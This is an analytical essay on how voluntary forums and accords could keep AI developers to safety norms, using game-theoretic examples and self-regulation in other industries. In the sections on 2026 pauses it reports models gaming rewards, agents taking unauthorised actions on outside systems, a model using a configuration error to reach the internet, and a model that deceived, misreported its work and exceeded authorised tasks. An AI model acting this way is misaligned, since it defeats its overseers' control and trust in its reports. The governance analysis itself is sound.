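Suppose five AI developers could each adopt a norm at a cost of 10, and each adoption raised public trust by an amount worth 3 to every developer. If all five adopted it, each would gain 15, or 5 after subtracting the cost. But any one of them could then gain 7 more by dropping the norm, because it would save 10 and lose only 3. This is true however many of the others comply, so an agreement reached at a forum would not hold by itself. For each developer to keep the norm, its standing and its conviction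 would together have to be worth more than 7 to it.

Lenox reports evidence from Responsible Care that a critical number of companies may keep a joint effort going even though each would gain by leaving it to the rest. He thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed without large chemical specialists such as Dow and DuPont, which gained most from a better reputation. Small companies could stay out with little objection.

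The leading AI developers are few and famous, so the public can tell them apart more easily than it could chemical companies. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that alignment and trust would increasingly separate successful AI companies from the rest, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right, a careless developer will mostly damage its own reputation, so there will be less of a shared reputation to free ride on. Legislators may distinguish less between developers than customers do. After that summer's security incidents, lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Lieu's office publicised. Such a law would probably also bind developers that had not had an incident.

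### When rivals' compliance makes a norm cheaper

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, said that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) had argued that such pressure could lead companies to invest less in safety than they should.

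The burden of being overtaken depends on what rivals do. A developer that delays a launch to finish its tests loses fewer customers if its rivals are also waiting. Say that keeping this norm costs a developer 10 if no rival keeps it, and 2 less for every rival that does. With r complying rivals, the burden is

C = 10 − 2r

Five hypothetical developers value compliance at 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3. Each value is S + P from the earlier accounting, with M set to zero.

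| Developer | Value it places on complying | Rivals already complying | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| Birch | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Cedar | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Dogwood | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Elm | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Ash finishes its tests even if nobody else does. That lowers Birch's burden to 8, so Birch complies too, which makes complying worthwhile for Cedar, and so on until even Elm complies. An observer who saw only the result might think all five cared a lot about testing.

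Now suppose that Birch values compliance at 7. Ash still complies, but Birch does not, because its burden would be 8. Cedar also values compliance at 7, and Dogwood and Elm value it less, so Ash is the only one that complies. Yet if all five started complying, each would have a burden of only 2 and none would want to stop. The same developers with the same values could therefore settle at either one complying or all five.

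In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a group's behavior can depend on one person. He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, another will join after seeing one rioter, another after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Everyone in this crowd ends up rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter needs to see two instead, only the first person riots, even though nobody else's threshold has changed.

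A forum could help Birch and Cedar without changing what either values. If they start on the same day, each has two complying rivals and a burden of 6, which is less than 7. Dogwood's burden then falls to 4 and Elm's to 2, so they follow. The forum only has to let Birch and Cedar tell each other that they would comply if the other did, and agree on a date. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the employees' letter. He said it helped to establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate, and he hoped they would start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. The developers' lawyers would want to be involved early, because Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that authorities could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors.

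The example depends on the burden falling as more rivals comply, which may not always happen. If four developers are waiting for their tests, the fifth could launch alone and take customers from all of them. Keeping the norm would then mean giving up a large gain, and the developers would again face something like the free-riding problem, where each does better by breaking the agreement. Askell and colleagues therefore expected cooperation to be easier when a company gains little by breaking an agreement that others keep. A company probably gains less by skipping a two-week delay than by skipping a year-long one.

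### What happens when a member leaves

Suppose all five developers are complying, with Birch still at 7, and a new owner takes over one of them and permanently abandons the norm. The effect on the others depends on which developer was taken over.

| Developer that leaves | Developers still complying in the end |
|---|---|
| Elm | Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood |
| Dogwood | Ash, Birch and Cedar |
| Birch | Ash |
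| Cedar | Ash |
| Ash | None |

If Elm leaves, the others' burden rises from 2 to 4, which they all accept. If Ash leaves instead, the burden also rises to 4, but Elm values compliance at only 3, so it leaves too. That raises the burden to 6, and Dogwood leaves. Birch and Cedar then face a burden of 8 and leave as well.

A forum should therefore give priority to keeping its keenest members, although it may be tempted to spend its time on the reluctant ones. Anthropic may be the industry's closest equivalent to Ash, because other developers copied its safety policy. So its decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause mattered more than the same decision by a reluctant developer would have.

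### Secret breaches and absent rivals

Coordination works only if developers can tell whether their rivals are complying. Suppose all five promise to comply, but each thinks any other developer has only a 70% chance of keeping its promise. Each then expects its burden to be 10 − (0.7 × 8) = 4.4, so Elm withdraws. With four left, the expected burden is 5.8 and Dogwood withdraws. With three left, it is 7.2 and both Birch and Cedar withdraw, leaving only Ash in the agreement even if nobody cheated.

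Secrecy also gives developers a reason to cheat. If 6 of Birch's 7 comes from fear of losing its standing and only 1 from conviction, then Birch would give up 1 and avoid a burden of 2 by breaking the norm secretly. It would therefore break the norm, as its rivals suspect.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in early training had improved over time, asked other developers to do the same, and suggested using this to measure the pace of development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fast fall suggests fast progress. Each developer would presumably calculate its own figure, so rivals would still need some reason to believe it.

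Publishing such figures could also make the race worse. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and found that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. Letting rivals check whether a developer has finished its tests would be safer than showing them how good its models are, but a measure of pace may not be much use without information about capabilities.

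A large developer outside the forum can undo an agreement even if every member complies at first and everyone knows this. Suppose an outsider's competition adds 4 to each member's burden. With all five complying, the burden is now 6, so Dogwood and Elm stop complying. The burden on the other three rises to 10, and Birch and Cedar stop too. Ash, which used to comply alone at 10, now faces 14 and also stops. No starting date would help, because the burden is too high for some members even when all five act together. The Frontier Model Forum faces competition from xAI and the Chinese developers, none of which belong to it.

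### What developers held back in 2026

Three leading developers disclosed in 2026 that they had slowed or stopped some of their own work. Anthropic's measures began in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model started gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for about a month. It was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

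Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August it slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

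OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed time to bring its monitoring, alignment and security up to the standard more capable models required. It reported great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

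Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that over the summer it had halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly halted its internal ones, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It said its evaluations had largely relied on a single layer of defence when they needed several. By the time of the disclosure, both kinds of evaluation and most training had resumed, but some environments had yet to be manually reviewed. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause.

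Zuckerberg disclosed on 15 September that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, by several months to work on safety and security. *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*, published in Mint, reports that he argued a company should delay a model it considers unsafe, without waiting for competitors to agree.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time, OpenAI will also train its frontier models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training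 AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. The model also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking first. But it was better at finishing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so OpenAI was giving up a model that was in some ways an improvement. OpenAI planned to find the cause of the problems and keep refining the underlying model.

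### After October

The companies kept competing much as before. Anthropic released a cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed that this did not look like a pause, although the heads of four developers had just endorsed a slower pace. Meta released its Muse Wonder models on 12 October (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). On 9 November it launched Muse Ember, which Zuckerberg promoted as offering more intelligence per dollar than Haiku 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026).

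By 26 November, OpenAI had released version 6.2 of Astra, about two months after shelving 6.1. It may have fixed the faults quickly or relaxed its standard, and we can't tell which from the release date alone. METR and Redwood Research also reported in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

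Meanwhile, the incentive to move quickly had grown. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development. Anthropic also went public that month at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so stock-market investors, as well as its earlier backers, may now object to long delays.

### Why the developers held back

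Security needs best explain the summer pauses. OpenAI stopped the kind of work in which its agents had caused trouble, then reviewed each workload and restarted it once it met the new requirements. Anthropic mainly paused its riskier environments and restarted most of them after adding monitoring. Neither company would have had a reason to resume so soon after making repairs if it had mainly wanted to slow AI development. Both also needed the repairs to protect themselves, since an agent that can escape from a test may be able to damage its developer's own systems.

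Fear of liability probably played some part in the pauses. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations may have had grounds to sue. Zuckerberg said that companies would face serious legal and financial consequences if their models caused harm, and he expected this to make them more careful. OpenAI and Anthropic did not give this reason for their pauses, but their lawyers are unlikely to have encouraged them to. Liability is a poor explanation for Anthropic's freeze in April, because Anthropic did not start looking for incidents until July.

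Regulators and legislators may have influenced what the companies disclosed more than what they stopped. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration about the delay to Astra. The White House was then planning to vet frontier models before release, so OpenAI had a reason to show that it could restrain itself. But that plan probably did not cause OpenAI to halt its riskiest runs, because it had done so immediately after the July incident. Official scrutiny had increased by the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and may have influenced that decision more, though California's lawsuit did not come until November.

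There is also some evidence that the companies were following norms. When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met its strictest security requirements. This is close to the evidence that was missing for most copied safety frameworks, that a developer paused work to put safeguards in place when a model approached a threshold set in advance. But OpenAI was also dealing with the July incident at the time, so we can't tell how long the framework alone would have delayed Astra.

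Anthropic's measures in February and April are better evidence of conviction, because few outsiders could have known if it had carried on. But models that game their rewards are also less useful. We also have only Anthropic's account, published when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is equally hard to interpret, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

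Zuckerberg sounded most like someone who had internalised a norm. In Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar…"* (2026), he says Meta delayed Muse as part of its everyday work, because this was clearly right for people and for Meta. Checkel would expect an internalised norm to produce this kind of answer. But Zuckerberg was also telling the public that his company had behaved better than its rivals, and he mentioned Meta's interest in the same sentence.

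### Whether a forum was involved

No forum played a documented part in any of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention one in their accounts of their summer pauses, and Zuckerberg presented Meta's delay as its own choice. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the developers had no formal agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's members may have exchanged useful warnings through its confidential channel. OpenAI said in its September post on Astra that it was helping industry partners define a common rating system for jailbreaks, which is the closest public sign of such work, but this concerned Astra's safeguards and does not explain the pauses.

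Anthropic learned from OpenAI through a public disclosure, without needing a forum. OpenAI's account of its July incident prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations, and Anthropic then reported three incidents. It also used the details OpenAI published to design simulations for testing its models. A forum could have passed on the same information, perhaps sooner.

The dates don't suggest a joint move either. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only on 18 August, and Anthropic announced its own at the end of the month, when most of its training had already resumed. Unless they told each other privately, each company, like Ash in the example, decided to pause without knowing that the other would too.

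This supports Zuckerberg's view that developers should act alone when the delay lasts a few weeks or months and fixes faults that would also hurt the company or its customers. It is little evidence about a long pause to prevent harm to everyone else. Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, which the company can decide for itself, and pacing across the field, which it says must be verifiable and needs government and industry to coordinate. It repeated its support for this coordinated approach in a September report on its incidents.

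The signatories of the White House accord have since come closer to acting together. On 3 December, officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the companies accepted common deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for controlling what its models do. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027. Because the deadlines are shared, no company has to go first. But the companies have agreed only to audits and internal controls, which are likely to cost them much less than delaying a model.

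## Features that make a voluntary forum effective

Several features could make a voluntary forum work better, including the outside auditors that the White House accord's signatories have promised to hire. Other industries have tried most of these features. Some only make it harder for a member to break a norm unnoticed. Others tie money or legal protection to membership, and a forum that adopts those may change its members' conduct without teaching them any norm.

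### Outside auditors

An auditor whom the developer doesn't control should raise S, the value of standing, by making breaches easier to discover. In the earlier example, standing was worth 8 and a one-in-four chance of discovery made S 2. An auditor who found and reported three out of four breaches would raise S to 6. If the same auditor reported only a third of the breaches they found, S would fall back to 2.

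The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme ran for years without compulsory auditors. Li, Khanna and Vidovic report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The programme had introduced review by industry peers by 1998, but only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information when the group repeated its experiment.

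The association approved compulsory certification in 2002. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives several reasons, including that outsiders had little regard for Responsible Care and that the law had come to require most of it. In 1988, 87% of the programme exceeded legal requirements, but by 2002 only 25% did. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor. They had until the end of 2007 to finish the first round, and have to renew every three years.

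Researchers could then compare members' plants before and after 2005, using plants outside the programme to allow for changes that affected the whole industry. If members' accidents fell by 5% and everyone else's by 4%, they could attribute about one percentage point of the fall to certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made this comparison for 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) examined emissions from 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect either. This casts doubt on the finding mentioned earlier, reported in a 2013 draft by Vidovic and two colleagues, that members began to pollute less than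 non-members after certification.

In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that plants already had their own reasons to prevent accidents, so certification could add little. They also found that the programme as a whole had no significant effect on accidents between 1995 and 2010. Its early success may not have lasted, or other companies may have caught up. This doesn't explain the result for pollution, where members had plenty of room to improve. Part of the reason may be that the auditors certified management systems, and a company could have an excellent procedure for reviewing its emissions every year and still emit a lot. An AI auditor who confirmed only that a developer had a safety team and a review process would leave the same gap.

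Auditors may also be reluctant to displease the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had someone else recheck a random selection of their reports. According to the published version, auditors under the usual system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new system, auditors were more truthful and the plants then polluted less.

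The Gujarat results are better evidence that audits can change conduct than anything from Responsible Care, although the plants were also trying to satisfy a regulator. They suggest a weakness in the White House accord, since each signatory will hire its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Hiring a famous auditing firm may not remove the problem, even though it has more reputation to lose than a small Indian one. Duflo and colleagues mention credit ratings as another market with this conflict, and the rating agencies were also famous, yet they overrated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The pooled funding that Anthropic wants for its embedded evaluators in the long term would help, provided the company doesn't also choose who gets the money. The Frontier Model Forum could collect the fees and assign auditors at random.

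### Inspection by peers

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, says utilities support INPO because they recognize that what one utility does affects all the others.

The utilities help INPO write performance objectives and commit to meeting them. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant to watch people at work and look for faults. INPO then rates the plant and keeps the rating private. But the companies' chief executives have to attend a meeting about the evaluations, so their peers know whose plants did badly.

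Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this harsh but private review and to the chief executives' involvement, and gives little credit to federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones. A forum would achieve a lot if it got the head of an AI company to follow safety testing this closely.

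Embarrassment in front of peers may not fully explain this, and INPO is not an ideal model for a forum without incentives, because it has an insurer and a regulator behind it. Captive International's *AM Best gives Nuclear Electric Insurance Excellent rating* (2019) quotes a ratings agency as saying that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities. Accounts of the industry commonly say that this insurer requires INPO membership and charges less for plants with good ratings. If so, a company that INPO expelled would struggle to insure its reactors, and M would be very large.

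Federal law also gives nuclear operators a financial reason to care how their peers run their plants. The commentator Reddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act requires each operator to buy the maximum available private insurance, and that every operator can owe an additional premium after a major accident at any plant. AI developers have no such shared liability, though they may lose some public trust after a competitor's accident.

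The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut down a nuclear plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO wrote a damning report, and the plant owner's president and chief executive both left in 1988. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work Li and colleagues cite, concluded that INPO succeeded because the regulator could threaten sanctions.

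Researchers can't tell how much INPO has improved safety by itself, because all the established utilities joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. They could eventually provide that comparison.

INPO is expensive. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and that INPO pursues safety regardless of cost. The leading AI developers could easily afford such dues, but they would worry about who came to inspect them. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories when they founded INPO, so a visiting engineer did not work for a competitor. OpenAI would be much less willing to let a Google engineer watch its staff train a model.

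No AI forum inspects its members like this. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would come closest. It would certify outside auditors, so competitors wouldn't have to inspect one another's offices. But it would lose some of the value of peer inspection, because few outsiders have trained a frontier model and know which shortcuts developers take.

### Confidential reports, as in aviation

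In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1976 by setting up a confidential reporting system run by the space agency NASA. A pilot who makes a mistake can describe it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before warning others about the danger. The FAA has promised not to use the reports against the people who send them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

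*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* argues that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, and that they could do something similar for AI. One such consortium is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials study safety data together. The FAA says the team's work helped reduce the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. But aircraft, training and navigation equipment were also improving, so we can't tell how much of the reduction the team caused.

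The Frontier Model Forum's members already share threat information, but they would be less willing to admit lapses to peers who could punish them. The aviation system sends such reports to a body that can't punish anyone and leaves serious cases to a different one. An AI forum could likewise have an independent office receive reports of skipped tests and near misses and pass on only the lessons, while auditors look for breaches separately.

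Hiding who sent a report would be much harder among AI developers than among airline pilots, because there are thousands of pilots but only six members of the Frontier Model Forum. A member that received an anonymous report would know it came from one of the other five, and its engineers could probably narrow them down from the technical details. The office might have to wait until several developers had reported similar problems before it warned anyone, which would be too late if the danger was urgent.

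The FAA's promise is also valuable to pilots only because the FAA could otherwise fine them or suspend their licences. A forum with no power to punish can't offer immunity. It can only promise secrecy, so the government would have to supply any legal protection. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law exempts those reports from public records requests and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Most near misses are not serious enough for the law to require a report, so it doesn't replace a forum's voluntary exchange, just as compulsory accident reports didn't replace NASA's system.

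Pilots report to NASA as individuals, without asking their airlines. A similar channel for AI engineers could reach the employees who know which tests their company skipped, and company lawyers would find it harder to slow down. Developers might reasonably object that an engineer could accidentally reveal trade secrets, so staff at the office receiving the reports would need to know enough about AI to recognise them.

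### A regulator in the background

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to examine when organisations keep their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched both them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

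These findings are compatible, even though regulators usually watch companies to punish violations. Managers who promise something under threat may see it as a way to satisfy the regulator and do no more than they need to. Those who volunteer are more likely to think the promise is worth keeping, and regular inspections make it harder to neglect later. Inspections can also reassure a company that its rivals are bearing the same burden. That reassurance would have kept Birch and Cedar from dropping out in the earlier example, where the agreement collapsed because each developer doubted the others.

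The facilities may have differed from the start, since a company that volunteers without a threat probably already cares more about the norm. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. A forum may therefore have the least effect on the members that most need to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can use an organisation's motivation to follow norms but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

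In September 2026, the American government was sending AI developers mixed signals about enforcement. When the companies signed an industry accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into several leading developers. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

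An investigation that follows a scandal looks more like an explicit threat than like the steady surveillance that seemed to help under the Clean Air Act. A developer that tightens its controls to placate the FTC may relax them once the case closes. The FTC could still make developers take voluntary promises more seriously, because federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. For example, it might take action against a developer that advertised outside audits but never hired an auditor. But this would also give developers a reason to keep their promises vague, just as SB 53 does.

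None of this is a membership incentive, because a regulator can penalise a developer whether or not it belongs to a forum. There would be a membership incentive if the regulator inspected members less often or accepted a forum's certificate as proof of good conduct.

### What competitors may agree on

A forum's members also need to know what they may lawfully agree on. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The legal risk for AI developers generally increases as an agreement gets closer to deciding what they sell and when.

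Sharing the technical details of an attack is fairly safe under antitrust law. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Developers can usually agree on a common safety test too, as long as they don't design it to shut out a competitor. An agreement to delay every new model by six months would be much riskier, because customers could no longer buy from a faster developer.

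The developers could not defend the delay just by arguing that it made everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that courts could not excuse an agreement on the ground that competition itself was harmful, and that the engineers should take that argument to Congress. A delay to finish a shared test might be easier to defend than a general slowdown, since it would be short and its purpose would be to check a product.

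Official encouragement does not necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, a 1940 case against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that tacit approval from government employees would not have given the companies immunity. This matters for the White House accord because its signatories accepted common deadlines in a meeting with officials. A shared deadline for hiring auditors is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but a shared date for releasing models might.

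Members can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Without an answer, they have less guidance than they used to, because the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts. He may be suspicious of a small group of leading developers.

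Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, but a broad exemption might also protect a cartel that presented its agreement as a safety measure. A narrow exemption could cover shared testing and require the agreement to be open to every developer. An exemption that covered only a particular forum's members would give developers a new material reason to join that forum.

### The White House accord since October

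Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for four layers of protection at each company. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for signs that they are gaining access to systems they shouldn't. A team inside the company checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor checks them independently. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure managers fix the problems.

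The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force.

On 4 October, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It first met in late October and is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by around the start of February 2027. According to Baker Botts, Ferguson is one of its vice chairs, and the force will consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies accountable. This could eventually give the companies a stronger reason to keep their promises than the accord does.

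CNA reports that when officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies also said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring an outside auditor is 31 December, and an auditor who started that day would have a month to examine a very complicated technology. The committees' first reviews will therefore probably rely mostly on what the companies say about themselves.

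The accord's success will depend a lot on who sees the audits. If only the board does, the auditor can help directors who want to improve safety, but competitors and the public can't praise or criticise the company for the results. The signatories have promised to meet regularly, and they could use these meetings to compare their auditors' main findings. This would make the meetings more like INPO's meetings of chief executives.

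### State laws and the European code

In its June 2026 proposal for a federal framework, OpenAI cited California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of a harmonised approach among the states. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's introduces outside audits. These laws apply to developers whether or not they join a forum, so a forum can help its members comply but can't cite their compliance as evidence that it has taught them a norm.

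The maximum fine for a violation of California's SB 53 is small for a company the size of Anthropic, at less than a millionth of its value when it went public. The frameworks that developers must publish may have more effect, since employees and journalists can compare a company's conduct with what it wrote.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, which is binding. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign it promise to write a safety framework, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, let independent outsiders evaluate their models. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the European Commission.

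This is a modest material benefit of signing. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's penalties give both a stronger reason to behave well. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. It is too early to know whether the Commission will impose fines on this scale.

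The Commission also convenes a taskforce of the code's signatories, which gives them a forum to discuss how to apply it. Those discussions could shape what developers regard as an adequate test, much as the OSCE helped write the laws that Eastern European governments passed to join the European Union. As with those governments, it would be hard to tell whether a developer had been persuaded or was just preparing for an inspection.

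Governments could add a bigger reward by buying only from developers that meet a standard. RAND, a research organisation, lists a programme that authorises AI developers for federal use as one possible model for improving AI security. Another is an industry consortium that certifies compliant companies. If the government accepted the consortium's certificates when it bought AI, an expelled member would lose sales. This would give the consortium power over its members, but would also let it keep out new competitors.

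| Feature | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | State laws | EU code | Does it bring membership incentives back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party verification | No announced check on members' conduct | Each company hires its own auditor | Audits in Illinois | Outside evaluations, with exceptions | No, unless customers, insurers or governments reward certified members |
| Peer inspection with consequences | None | Regular meetings, but no peer inspections announced | None | None | No if the only consequence is embarrassment; yes if insurance or sales depend on it |
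| Confidential exchange | Yes, mainly among members | No exchange announced | California requires incident reports to the state | Incident reports to the authorities | Yes if only members receive the information; no if every developer can |
| Regulator in the background | No direct link | FTC investigation; possible legal force later | Yes, with small fines in California | Yes, with potentially large fines | No if penalties apply equally to outsiders; yes if members get easier treatment, as under the EU code |
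| Legal room to cooperate | Members' own agreement; its director has asked for clearer guidance | Officials attend, which doesn't guarantee immunity | No exemption from federal antitrust law | No general exemption from competition law | No if every developer can use it; yes if it covers only members |
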